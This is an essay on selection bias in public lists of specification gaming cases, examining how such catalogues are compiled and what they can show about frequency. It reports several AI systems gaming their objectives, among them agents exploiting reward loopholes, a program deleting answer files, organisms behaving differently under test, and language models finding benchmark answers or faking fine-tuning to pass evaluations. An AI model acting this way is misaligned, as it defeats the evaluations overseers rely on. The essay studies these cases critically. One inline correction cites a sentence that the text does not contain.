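# Selection effects in curated lists of specification gaming examples

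## What the lists contain and what they are cited to show

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective of an AI system without achieving the outcome its designer intended. When the objective is a reward signal, researchers often call it reward hacking. Several people keep public collections of such cases. The best known is a spreadsheet that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began in April 2018 (the "master list" below).

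Policy briefs, teaching materials and research papers cite these collections as evidence about how optimization behaves. The cases were listed because somebody noticed them, thought them worth telling and passed them on, rather than being drawn at random, so they may differ from cases in general. Statisticians call this kind of difference a selection effect.

### Objectives, rewards and evolution

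Most machine learning adjusts a system to improve a number, which is calculated by an objective function that a person chooses. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes between what the designer wants, the proxy the designer writes down, and what the system ends up doing. For example, a designer might want a robot to move a mug across a room quickly without breaking anything, and write a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness. Gaming becomes possible wherever the formula differs from what the designer wants.

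In reinforcement learning, the system, usually called an agent, acts in an environment step by step. At each step it observes the state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that the reward function computes. Training pushes the agent towards actions that maximise the expected value of its total reward, Σ γ^(t−1) r(x_t, u_t), where x_t is the state at step t, u_t is the action, r is the reward function and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The designer's purpose enters that sum only through r, so if r rewards the wrong behaviour, nothing else in the formula corrects it.

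Evolutionary search can also produce specification gaming. A program generates a population of candidate designs, scores each with a fitness function, keeps the better ones, changes them at random and repeats this over many generations. One example comes from the master list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, which survives in a copy stored in a public code repository in April 2024. A researcher bred virtual creatures for jumping and scored each by the height of whichever block had started closest to the ground. The creatures evolved a long vertical pole and flipped over, which raised that block without a jump.

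### The boat and the brick

The most retold case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI had included CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game, in an internal benchmark of racing games for reinforcement learning agents. Most people who play it understand that the goal is to finish the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. But players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

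The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, repeatedly knocking over three targets and timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The fault lay in treating the score as a measure of racing, so this is a misspecified objective and not a malfunction in the game. In other listed cases, the system exploits an environment bug, meaning a fault in the simulator, game or hardware.

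The Lego case needs more background because the original paper covers the famous part in about half a sentence. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. They first tried a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 for everything else. The agent learned nothing useful, because random movement almost never stacks two bricks. They then added shaping rewards, which are smaller rewards for steps along the way. Getting the fingers to the first brick earned 0.125, lifting it earned 0.25 and stacking it earned 1. Further rewards grew smoothly as the arm closed the remaining distances.

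Popov and colleagues based the lifting reward on the assumption, stated in their reward table, that a brick can be 3 cm above the table only if the arm is holding it. Whether that is true depends on which point of the brick the program measures. According to *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post on DeepMind's website, the reward at some stage of the work was based on the height of the brick's bottom face. Tipping the brick over raises that face off the table without a grasp, and the agent learned to do this.

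Popov and colleagues mention the flip alongside two other surprises they met while designing the reward. In one, the agent learned to grasp the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it would not stack because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. They present all three as warnings about how carefully shaping rewards must be written, then report their main result, that the trained system stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. The DeepMind post describes the flip but omits the success rate, which it had no particular need to include because its subject was gaming. Still, a reader who knows the project only from the post is likely to think the robot never learned to stack.

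### Where the collections came from

One ancestor of the master list comes from Gwern Branwen's essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which investigates a story that lecturers have told students for decades. In the story, an army trains a neural network to spot tanks in photographs, then discovers that the network has learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Branwen collected versions going back to 1992, which disagree about which army it was, what the photographs showed and what the network had learned. He concluded that the incident probably never happened, and that the story most likely came from a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked a speaker at a conference in the 1960s. He advised using real cases instead, and closed the essay with some, which he introduced as "a few examples I have found or recall".

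In March 2018, Joel Lehman and a large group of colleagues published *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, an anthology of stories from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures. They knew of no earlier collection. They explain that the stories had stayed among practitioners because scientific papers have little room for them, and researchers instead fix the bug, change the experiment and reduce the surprise to a single data point. They describe the collection as fact-checked. A month earlier, Irpan (2018), a machine learning researcher, had published *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, a long critique that included several such cases. He warned that he mostly cited papers from Berkeley, Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI because that work was "most visible to me".

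Krakovna merged these lists and a few others into one spreadsheet with a common format and a form that anyone could use to submit a case. It had 30 entries when she announced it in April 2018. Readers then sent in about 20 more, bringing the total to 50 by the time she wrote a retrospective, in which she estimated that she had spent roughly ten hours on the project. DeepMind reported a total of around 60 in a post of April 2020. The stored copy from April 2024 has 62, and there seems to be no later published count.

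The list doubled in two years and then nearly stopped growing. The original sources in the 2024 copy date from 1983 to 2021. Only one of the 62 entries concerns a language model. In that case, a coding error at OpenAI reversed the sign of the reward for a text generator, which then produced fluent but obscene text. Anyone who cites the master list in 2026 is citing a record of evolved creatures, Atari games and simulated robots, made almost entirely before the systems that now dominate the field existed.

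In *Specification Gaming Examples*, 26 of the 62 entries, or about four in ten, came from three earlier collections. Twelve are credited wholly or partly to the digital evolution anthology, two more give it as their original source, ten are credited to Branwen and two to Irpan. Many of the rest came from named volunteers, and four from anonymous submissions. The original sources include journal articles, but also a Hacker News comment and a tweet about a Roomba that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors on the back. The list has columns for title, description, video, authors, original source and credit, but none for how many runs the researchers made or how many of those runs showed the behaviour.

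Newer collections have begun to cover language models. In September 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published one in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026). Rogero repeats three "early examples" from DeepMind's post (the boat, a robot hand that fooled its human judge, and a simulated walker that slid along the ground), then lists incidents from 2026 in date order. In March, for example, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the answers online and decoded them. Several of his items give a percentage of attempts or of successes, and the master list has no field for these figures. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, refer readers to another curated web page of examples.

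### Three different claims

The lists are popular largely because they are fun to read. *How AI Agents Cheat*, a November 2018 post on the blog Kottke, introduced the spreadsheet to a general audience and reproduced a few favourites. Teachers use single cases. For example, Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) includes questions for students about the boat race and its implications for self-driving cars and robotics. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, also has an entry for the boat. It lists the timing as post-deployment, although OpenAI observed the behaviour while training an agent for an internal benchmark.

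The more serious citations serve different purposes, and some are meant to show only that gaming occurs. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 theory paper, begins by stating that it is "well known" that optimising a proxy can lead to unintended outcomes, and supports this with the boat and with an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. Because the claim is only that this can happen, one well-documented case is enough to establish it. Rudner and Toner are nearly as careful. They write that researchers have seen gaming "repeatedly in research settings", refer readers to Krakovna's list for more, and add that the simplest failures, such as a robot exploiting a simulator bug, usually come to light well before deployment.

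Others cite the lists to show that gaming takes many forms. Çağatan and Zhao cite the DeepMind post for gaming "across a variety of environments and algorithms". Krakovna's favourite argument is also of this type. She has found that people shown one example tend to answer that the designer could simply close that loophole, an answer that no longer sounds workable when they are shown fifty. I think this argument doesn't need a random sample, since what matters is that the loopholes differ from one another. But the total of 62 is a rough guide to how much they differ, because three entries come from a single 1994 paper on evolved creatures, three more come from a single 2018 paper on learned reward models, and one entry on a hide-and-seek game covers four separate exploits.

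(Correction: the garbled sentence above that begins "This seems to me" should read: "Her argument needs no random sample, since what matters is that the loopholes differ from one another.")

DeepMind's 2020 post makes a third claim, that gaming is frequent. Krakovna and colleagues write, "These behaviours are common, and we have collected around 60 examples so far", and near the end they add that the list demonstrates "the magnitude of the problem". The first sentence does not explicitly present the examples as evidence that gaming is common, and the post has a separate argument for concern. Designers find it hard to write down exactly what they mean, and a stronger algorithm can find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss. That is a reason to expect gaming, and perhaps more of it over time, but neither this argument nor the count of 60 establishes a frequency, since the 60 cases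 could have come from 200 projects or 200,000.

The lists lack a denominator, the total number of occasions on which gaming could have happened, whether or not it did. One also needs the pass rate, the share of gaming cases that somebody notices, reports and gets onto a list. Without it, a short list might mean that gaming is rare or only that few people report it. Branwen doubts that biased training data often ruins deployed systems, partly because, if it did, people ought to be able to supply plenty of real examples in place of the tank legend. Krakovna and colleagues present a long list alongside the word "common", while Branwen takes a short one as a sign of rarity, and both need to know the pass rate.

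In its post about the boat, the most famous entry, OpenAI is cautious about how often such failures occur. It says that using imperfect but easily measured proxies often "works well" but sometimes leads to undesired or even dangerous actions.

How frequent gaming is also depends on the unit counted. The run rate is the share of runs in which gaming occurs, the task rate is the share of tasks in which it occurs at least once, and the project rate is the share of research projects in which it occurs at least once. These rates can differ widely. The Lego work counts towards the project rate because the agent flipped the brick at some point while the team was designing the reward. But the finished system stacked the bricks in 955 of 1,000 test trials, so it would add almost nothing to the run rate.

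## From a training run to a published story

A case passes through several hands before it appears on a list. A team runs a project, and at some point its agent games the objective, or never does. Somebody has to notice. Somebody then has to describe the behaviour where others can find it, and a curator has to come across the description and accept it. As a formula:

entries = projects × project rate × pass rate

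The pass rate is itself a product of three smaller shares: cases noticed, noticed cases reported, and reported cases accepted.

Nobody has counted the projects that could have supplied an entry to the master list. If there were 10,000, a round number used only for illustration, the list's 62 entries would fit any project rate and pass rate whose product is 0.0062.

| Project rate | Projects with gaming | Pass rate needed for 62 entries |
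|---|---|---|
| 0.62% | 62 | 100% |
| 1% | 100 | 62% |
| 5% | 500 | 12.4% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 2.1% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.62% |

The list is equally consistent with every row. If 1 percent of projects produce gaming, it is rare and volunteers have recorded most cases. At a rate of 30 percent, gaming is routine and 98 of every 100 cases never reached the list. The list rules out only rates below 0.62 percent, because it can't hold more cases than occurred. That limit is slightly too high, since several entries come from the same project. If the true number of projects is 100,000, every pass rate in the table falls to a tenth of its value.

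Ordinary losses at each stage are enough to produce a pass rate of 2 percent. This happens if teams notice half of their cases and write up a fifth of those, and curators find and accept a fifth of the write-ups. The pass rate can also change while the amount of gaming stays the same. Readers sent Krakovna about 20 cases after her announcement, but this doesn't mean that gaming had become more common, because people who already knew of a case now had somewhere to send it.

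### Runs, tasks and projects

The formula uses the rate of gaming per project, but experiments usually measure the rate per run. If each run has a probability r of gaming, and the runs are independent, the chance that a project of n runs contains at least one case is 1 − (1 − r)^n. If r is 1 percent, that chance is 26 percent for 30 runs and 95 percent for 300. So the rate per project can rise over the years because computing gets cheaper and people do more runs, even if r stays the same.

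Three hundred runs is not many. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods in which a language model writes and revises reward functions, allows 40 training runs for one full search, so eight searches exceed 300 runs. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions on a toy grid world with ten trials of each, or about 52,000 runs for every setting they compared.

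The weak assumption is that runs are independent. Runs in one project share a reward function and a simulator, so a loophole open to one run is usually open to all of them. In the extreme case, every run exploits a loophole in some projects, and no run does in the rest. If 1 percent of all runs in the field involved gaming, then only 1 percent of projects would see any, rather than the 95 percent calculated by assuming independence. Real projects fall somewhere between these two cases, and the share of runs that involve gaming isn't enough to work out where.

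The task rate can differ from the run rate. Suppose a team tries a model on 100 tasks, ten times each, and finds gaming in 10 of the 1,000 runs. The run rate is 1 percent. The task rate is also 1 percent if all ten runs were on one badly written task, but 10 percent if they were on ten different tasks. Either way the project counts once. Gaming is sometimes concentrated like this. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking by coding agents, every model gamed the 9 ambiguous problems far more often than the 145 unambiguous ones.

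Even when the rate is counted per run, someone has to decide which runs to include in the denominator. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 9 of 67 trained policies (a policy is the behaviour an agent has learned) earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reward, and the two raters, both authors of the paper, judged all nine unnatural. That is 13 percent of all the policies and 100 percent of the high-scoring ones. The 13 percent is calculated over the whole batch, including policies that scored too little to have much opportunity to game the reward. A person who first picked out the apparent successes would find 100 percent.

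The naturalness marks alone would not establish gaming, because the raters gave the lowest possible mark in 70 of their 73 ratings of humanoid clips, including clips of policies that earned little reward. The team's control is better evidence. They wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and these earned about as much reward as the trained ones. The reward function for walking and crawling therefore also rewards movements that are neither, whatever oddities training may add.

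As with the Lego brick, a list entry shows only that gaming happened at least once, and the more runs a project has, the less we can infer from it about what the system usually did. At this step, the list makes gaming look more frequent than it was. The later steps mostly remove cases.

### What makes somebody look

Anyone who watches a simulated walker for a few seconds can see that it is sliding along the ground instead of walking, but much specification gaming is harder to notice. The stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* are useful here because many of them describe the moment a researcher became suspicious.

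Peter Krcah, who bred the jumping creatures, had already closed one loophole before the famous one appeared. His first fitness function measured the highest point a creature's centre of gravity reached, and it sometimes rewarded tall towers that didn't move. His second function produced some creatures with scores nearly ten times better than before. The scores alone looked like a breakthrough, and he found out about the flip by watching the creatures.

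In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but he got nearly perfect solutions almost immediately. He found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. The evolved software was applying a force so large that the number overflowed and came out as zero, which the fitness function scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

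Another team used evolution to repair faulty programs, scoring each candidate by how closely its output matched the correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates got perfect scores at once, though the programs were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, after which the test gave every candidate full marks.

Charles Ofria's case took longer to work out. He wanted to hold constant the rate at which his digital organisms copied themselves, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The rate stayed flat for a while and then rose. He realised that the inputs in the test environment never changed, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying whenever those inputs appeared. When he randomised the inputs, the rate kept rising, because organisms now did the rewarded tasks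 only some of the time and had a fair chance of passing the test. He ended up tracking whole lineages in the main environment.

In all four cases a result contradicted a prediction. A score was better or came earlier than expected, or a curve that should have been flat wasn't. Ofria's case shows this most clearly, because a researcher with no expectation about the curve would have had no reason to investigate it. Sometimes the prediction has to come from outside the team. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of explosions, and his group was delighted with the high scores until a specialist said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could take the layouts seriously.

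Researchers investigate results that surprise them, but surprise is only loosely connected with gaming, so they also suspect legitimate results. A system run by Babak Hodjat solved a logic problem with what looked like too few rules. His team expected to find a bug in the scoring, so they tested the solution on every possible case, and it passed them all.

Gaming is easy to miss when it produces a good but unremarkable score. If three runs out of 300 game the objective and the team watches ten runs chosen at random, it has about a 10 percent chance of catching at least one. Researchers usually watch the best performers instead, so they are more likely to catch an exploit that beats every honest solution than one that only matches them. Lists that depend on this kind of attention will overrepresent spectacular exploits.

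Watching videos of a policy has limits too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared the benchmark's own scores with two raters' judgments of whether the robot had completed its task in video clips. The correlation, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, was 0.78 for Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button, but only 0.36 for Assistax, in which robots help patients, and 0.26 for the humanoid tasks. One Assistax policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Because force doesn't show up on video, the scratching would have passed for a success if a separate measure in the benchmark, built to reflect human preferences, hadn't given the policy a poor score.

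The raters also agreed less on naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than on completion (0.83). They felt highly confident in all of their naturalness ratings for humanoids, 60 percent of those for Meta-World and 47 percent of those for Assistax. These figures are rough because there were only two raters, but they fit the general pattern that people can quickly tell when a two-legged body is moving wrongly and have much weaker intuitions about a robot arm.

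Differences in how likely cases are to reach a list distort the mix of cases on it as well as the total. For example, a humanoid might flail in 100 projects and an arm might press too hard in another 100. If 30 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second reach a list, it will show 30 cases of flailing for every case of pressing too hard, even though the two problems are equally common.

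Software that judges video doesn't solve this by itself. Some methods in the comparison use a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to rate how well a policy did. In the team's own study, such a model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the relevant outcome. People inspecting the clips noticed the problem and re-rendered them. If no one had checked, those scores would have fed into the next round of reward design.

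SoerenMind (2019) tried to collect cases that others miss by asking readers of the forum LessWrong, *What are some good examples of gaming that is hard to detect?* The only answer came from SoerenMind, who later disowned it. It described an agent whose policy looks good to humans but isn't, and named no real case. One other reader suggested adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a classifier mislabels them. Very few people seem to have seen the question, so the lack of examples is weak evidence about whether hidden gaming is rare or widespread.

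### Asking researchers for their stories

A case that somebody has noticed may still go unpublished. To find such cases, Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution and received 90 submissions. They published 32 in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which they call a "greatest hits" collection, covering the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind an accepted submission became a co-author, an arrangement they borrowed from an earlier paper that Tim Taylor had organised.

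Researchers ordinarily gain nothing by publicising a bug in their own simulator, but that offer gave them a publication. As a result, people presumably reported a far higher share of the cases they remembered than usual, at least among those who read the mailing lists and were still in the field. People who had left the field or forgotten their cases sent nothing.

The anthology published 32 of the 90 submissions, or 36 percent. The organisers don't describe the other 58, which may have been duplicates, dull, or hard to verify. Not all 32 are examples of gaming, because the anthology also includes valid solutions that nobody expected and parallels with biology. Twelve entries on the master list credit the anthology wholly or partly, and the drop from 32 to 12 is partly due to the list's narrower subject. The organisers don't say how many researchers the call reached, and researchers who had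 never seen a surprising result had nothing to submit.

Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why such results stay out of papers. Surprise is subjective, and many scientists consider it outside the bounds of science. The surprising behaviour usually had nothing to do with the research question, or got in its way. And by convention authors present their final, successful experiments as if they had done no others, and reviewers often punish those who don't. They write that the phenomenon is "nowhere to be found in the academic literature", but earlier in the paper they say, more plausibly, that some such results have been published and most have not.

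Two of their stories show how much this step can depend on chance, although neither involves a fitness function going wrong. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, found that some simulated populations kept a costly gene that they should have lost. He thought this was an uninteresting artifact of the software until he presented it at a laboratory meeting, where colleagues told him that real organisms have similar overlapping genes, which evolution can't easily remove. In the other story, reviewers of a paper on digital organisms noticed that the data fell into two groups, and the researchers then found that some organisms had doubled their genomes. The publication process usually filters out such surprises, but in this case it led to the discovery of one.

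"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" concludes from the diversity and abundance of its material that surprise in digital evolution is common. That may well be true, but 90 submissions, drawn from an unknown number of researchers over several decades, can't establish it, for the same reason that 62 entries can't. The contributors' expert opinion is better support, since they have seen their own discarded runs and say that every experienced colleague knows the phenomenon.

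*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, published in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020, suggests that future work could measure how often researchers are surprised, starting with a survey. Because a survey would rely on self-reports, the paper adds that a study could go further and record physiological signals while researchers work, at some expense. Nobody seems to have run the survey since.

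### Surveys of how people write rewards

The closest substitute is a survey by Booth and colleagues of 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning, 92 percent of whom said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. That means writing a reward, training an agent, looking at what it does, then changing the reward and training again. The survey did not ask how often the agent gamed an early version, but this process gives gaming many chances to occur, and each fix removes a case before anyone outside the team could hear of it.

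Their second study comes closer to measuring a rate. They asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The experts chose the learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Fifty-three percent of them wrote rewards whose best policy departed significantly from what they wanted.

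In the grid world, the agent has to drink before it can eat, so it seems reasonable to give some reward for quenching thirst. However, if being hungry and not thirsty earns at least as much reward as having eaten, the best policy is to walk to the water and drink for the rest of the episode. Booth and colleagues found that such mistakes arose because experts tended to treat the reward as a grade for each situation, whereas the algorithm maximises the total reward over time.

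These participants weren't selected for having a good story, so the figure of 53 percent has a proper denominator. It suggests that the lower rows of the table, where gaming is frequent and the pass rate is tiny, are worth taking seriously. The figure is not the rate of gaming in real projects, though. Some of these faulty rewards may have done no harm in training, because an agent doesn't always find the best policy for its reward. Real projects also allow more time for checking than a short exercise does, but they usually have far more than four numbers to get wrong.

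Published papers give little help in choosing between the rows, because many don't fully describe the reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an episode. For the other nine, the researchers had to write to the authors. Eight groups explained how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error, adjusting weights or features until the learned driving was satisfactory.

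*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* applied eight simple sanity checks to published rewards and found that flaws were prevalent. It is one of the few sources whose cases come from papers that other people had published as successes, rather than from volunteers. The checks identify faults in a reward, but they don't show whether a car trained on it exploited them. The researchers conjecture that papers with incomplete descriptions have worse rewards, but they haven't tested this, which would take a sample of more than ten papers.

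### Failed runs and positive results

Unpublished results are a wider problem in machine learning. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) is a systematic review of work that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. It found anecdotal and statistical evidence that researchers leave negative results unpublished, or select what they report so that a negative result looks positive.

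Another sign comes from sciences that use machine learning as a tool. Across published studies, reported accuracy falls as the sample size grows, even though training on more data should not make a model less accurate. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) attributes the pattern to overfitting, where models learn noise peculiar to their data, and to publication bias. Measured accuracy varies widely by chance in small samples, so if mostly the lucky studies get published, small studies will look better than large ones.

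Neither paper is about gaming, but the same habits would hide it in two ways. If a team recognises that an agent has gamed its reward, the team counts the run as a failure and leaves it out, as it does with other failures. If the team doesn't recognise the gaming, it reports the run as a success. The second outcome is worse for anyone estimating how often gaming happens, because the case then counts as evidence that the method works.

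Publication bias has the opposite effect on papers about gaming itself. A researcher who tests whether a model will cheat can more easily publish a finding that it does than a finding that it doesn't. Experiments on gaming may therefore overstate how readily it happens, even though ordinary research understates it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence on reward hacking as a weak positive signal from two studies. It treats the studies as having shown that models can behave this way, and leaves open whether they would do so in natural conditions. Two positive studies are about what one would expect if the behaviour is common, but also if experiments in which it failed to appear go unpublished.

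Practitioners who write about their field tend to assume that reward hacking is common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "a practical daily issue" without giving a count, and in the same passage cites DeepMind's catalogue for its dozens of real cases. If both claims are true, the fraction of cases that reach the catalogue must be tiny, since a daily problem would produce dozens of cases within a few months even in a single laboratory.

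*Littlewood's Law and the Global Media*, an essay on the same website as Branwen's piece about the tanks, gives the opposite warning. It argues that as the world grows, reporters can fill any amount of space with true but wildly unrepresentative stories. Ten anecdotes about bad behaviour are informative in a village of 100 people, but they reveal almost nothing in a population of 10 billion, where even absurdly unlikely things happen to someone.

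The essay's advice to discount such anecdotes almost entirely goes too far for specification gaming. Its examples are rare events with unusual causes, such as a hoaxer with a brain tumour. Many of the listed gaming cases share one ordinary cause, a score that measured the wrong thing. The experts in the grid world made that kind of mistake more than half the time.

How much each filter matters depends on what a reader looks at. Suppose that gaming occurred in 3,000 of the 10,000 projects in the earlier example, a true rate of 30 percent. Suppose also that half of all the projects end in a paper, and that 60 of those papers mention the gaming. Someone who read all 5,000 papers would find it in 1.2 percent of them and might conclude that it hardly ever happens, while someone who read only a list compiled from the 60 would find it in every entry.

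## How curators choose and how stories are retold

Krakovna, who curates the master list, clarifies or shortens the summary of each submission and decides whether it fits the definition. She credits the compilers of the earlier lists and the people who fill in the form with finding and summarising the cases. She had spent ten hours on the list by the time it had 50 entries, an average of 12 minutes each. That is long enough to read a submission and follow a link, but not to check a paper's methods, and she doesn't mention checking whether the behaviour happened as reported when she describes the job.

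Some readers treat a case's inclusion on the list as evidence that it happened. One wrote that before the list existed, they used to make up examples in conversation without being sure that any had occurred, and that the list gave them many they knew had happened. Readers can check a case through the links to original sources, but the links don't show that anyone has done so.

Krakovna's April 2018 post announcing the list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, gives her rule for including examples. She calls specification gaming a "somewhat vague category" and limits it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". She also excludes results that are merely surprising.

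A list needs some such rule, because nearly every trained system is suboptimal. But the rule excludes mild cases of gaming along with irrelevant cases. Suppose a cleaning robot's reward gives slightly too much weight to speed, so the robot leaves the corners dusty. The designer wrote the wrong reward and the robot did what the reward favoured, but the dusty corners are not clearly a hack. If most gaming is this mild, the list would leave most of it out.

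Some entries in the April 2024 copy don't clearly meet the rule. One describes a robot arm with a deliberately disabled gripper that learned to force the gripper open by hitting a box, which could pass for an ingenious solution. Another describes a general weakness of planning systems rather than a particular event. A third concerns Elite Dangerous, a video game in which computer-controlled ships acquired overpowered weapons, apparently through a networking fault, and the entry names no objective for the ships. The list has no record of the submissions Krakovna turned down, so nobody outside can calculate the share she accepts, which is the last factor in the pass rate.

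Language models have made it harder to decide what counts as specification gaming. Suppose a user asks a coding model to debug a program and the model deletes the failing test. Some researchers say this is not specification gaming, because deleting a test doesn't debug the code even if the request is read literally, and outside training there may be no score to win. Others count any behaviour that an evaluation would have scored highly even though its designer didn't want it. The live spreadsheet has gained at least one case of this newer kind since the 2024 copy was made, so the copy understates how much the list now covers language models. In the new case, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes pretended to fine-tune another model to pass an evaluation.

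### What being fun favours

Krakovna thinks the list spread because it is fun, standardised, up to date, comprehensive and collaborative. She puts fun first and mentions how many people had posted their favourite examples on Twitter. Forum posts were still linking to her announcement in July 2026.

Choosing examples for fun favours cases that a reader can picture. Of the 62 entries, 28 link to a video or an image. A simulated robot rewarded for keeping a pancake off the ground learned to throw it as high as it could, which is funny and takes one sentence to explain. A reward that made a robot 4 percent slower than it should be wouldn't be funny, and few people would post it as a favourite. Readers also learn from the list what a good example looks like, so the cases they send in will probably resemble the ones already there.

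### Entries that arrive together

The digital evolution anthology and Branwen account for 24 of the 62 entries, so examples that the anthology's mailing lists didn't reach, or that Branwen didn't read, had less chance of being included.

Individual contributors can also shape the list. The researcher Jan Leike is credited with five entries, all about systems whose reward came from a trained model instead of a hand-written formula. Three other people, David Ha, Peter Vamplew and Jesús Higueras, are credited with reporting their own work. If nobody in a research group knew about the list, its case could be added only after an outsider noticed it.

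Some projects supplied several of the 62 entries. Three entries each come from the 1994 paper on evolved creatures, the 2018 paper on learned reward models, and PlayFun, a program that plays Nintendo games. Two each come from the program-repair tool GenProg, a study of the Atari game Q*bert, a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, and Eurisko, a discovery program of the early 1980s. Counting each project once reduces the total to 52.

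This matters to anyone who calculates percentages from the list. Suppose that entries from one project always agree on the feature of interest, such as whether the system was evolved or trained. If project i supplied m_i entries, the list is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = (Σ m_i)² / Σ m_i²

The numerator is 62², or 3,844. The denominator is 88, the sum of 27 for the three projects with three entries each, 16 for the four with two, and 45 for the rest. Dividing gives an effective number of about 44. In a random sample, this would raise the margin of error on a share near one half from about 12 percentage points to about 15. The correction accounts only for chance and doesn't address the larger problem of which projects got onto the list.

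### Estimating the missing cases from overlap

Ecologists have a method for counting animals they can't see, called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back, then later catch a second batch and count the tags. If n₁ is the size of the first catch, n₂ the size of the second and m the number of tagged fish in the second, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If you tag and release 100 fish, then catch 100 and find that 20 have tags, the lake holds about 500 fish. The second catch contained a fifth of the tagged fish, so it probably contained a fifth of all the fish.

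Two lists of gaming cases resemble the two catches in a capture-recapture estimate of an animal population. The anthology has 32 stories, the master list has 62 entries, and they share 14, which gives an estimate of 142 cases in the world. Together the lists contain 80 different cases, so a reader might conclude that volunteers have found more than half of the total.

That conclusion would be wrong, because the 14 shared cases reached the master list from the anthology. Copying increases the overlap, which makes the estimated total too small. An ecologist would make the same mistake by putting tagged fish into the second net. If Krakovna had copied all 32 stories, the formula would give 32 × 62 / 32 = 62, and her list would seem complete.

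The credits offer a partial way around this. Six of the 12 entries that credit the anthology also credit another person (Janelle Shane on four, Luke Muehlhauser and James Koppel on one each). If those three people had found their six cases without the anthology and the other eight shared entries were copies, the second catch would shrink to 54 entries with 6 in common, and the estimate would double to 288. But the spreadsheet doesn't show whether the three people already knew the cases or read them in the anthology.

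Compilers can also cause the opposite error. If they leave out cases because another list already has them, the overlap will be too small and the estimated total too large. In the 2024 copy, no entry credits both Branwen and the anthology. Taken literally, that is an overlap of zero, so the formula would divide by zero.

Even if the lists were independent, the estimate could be wrong, because the method also assumes that every case is equally easy to catch. A funny case with a video is likely to turn up on both lists and a dull one on neither, which again makes the estimated total too low. Gaming that nobody noticed can't be on any list, so overlap can't reveal it. Two people could get a usable estimate of the number of published cases by searching the same papers under the same rule without seeing each other's results, which is nearly the opposite of how the existing lists were compiled.

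### Where the entries come from

The master list has a column for the original source of each case, and the sources vary widely. The 62 entries are sorted below by the source given in that column.

| Kind of source | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article, conference paper or preprint | 45 | A soccer robot that vibrated against the ball because touching it earned reward |
| Post by a company or laboratory | 4 | The boat race |
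| Magazine article or news report | 3 | Eurisko falsely adding its name as the author of valuable items |
| Video or slide deck | 4 | A creature that left the simulated room instead of clinging to its ceiling |
| Personal or developer's post | 3 | A four-legged robot that carried a ball by lodging it in a leg joint |
| Bug report, forum comment or tweet | 3 | The Roomba |

Most entries therefore rest on research papers, a better basis than the list's reputation for funny stories might suggest. Still, the type of source is only a rough guide to how well anyone can check a case. As the Lego case showed, a paper may contain very little about the behaviour that made it famous. The entry on a robot arm that moved the whole table, instead of sliding a block across it, comes from a bug report on GitHub, a code-sharing site. But the report concerns a public simulator, so another researcher could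 run the task to check.

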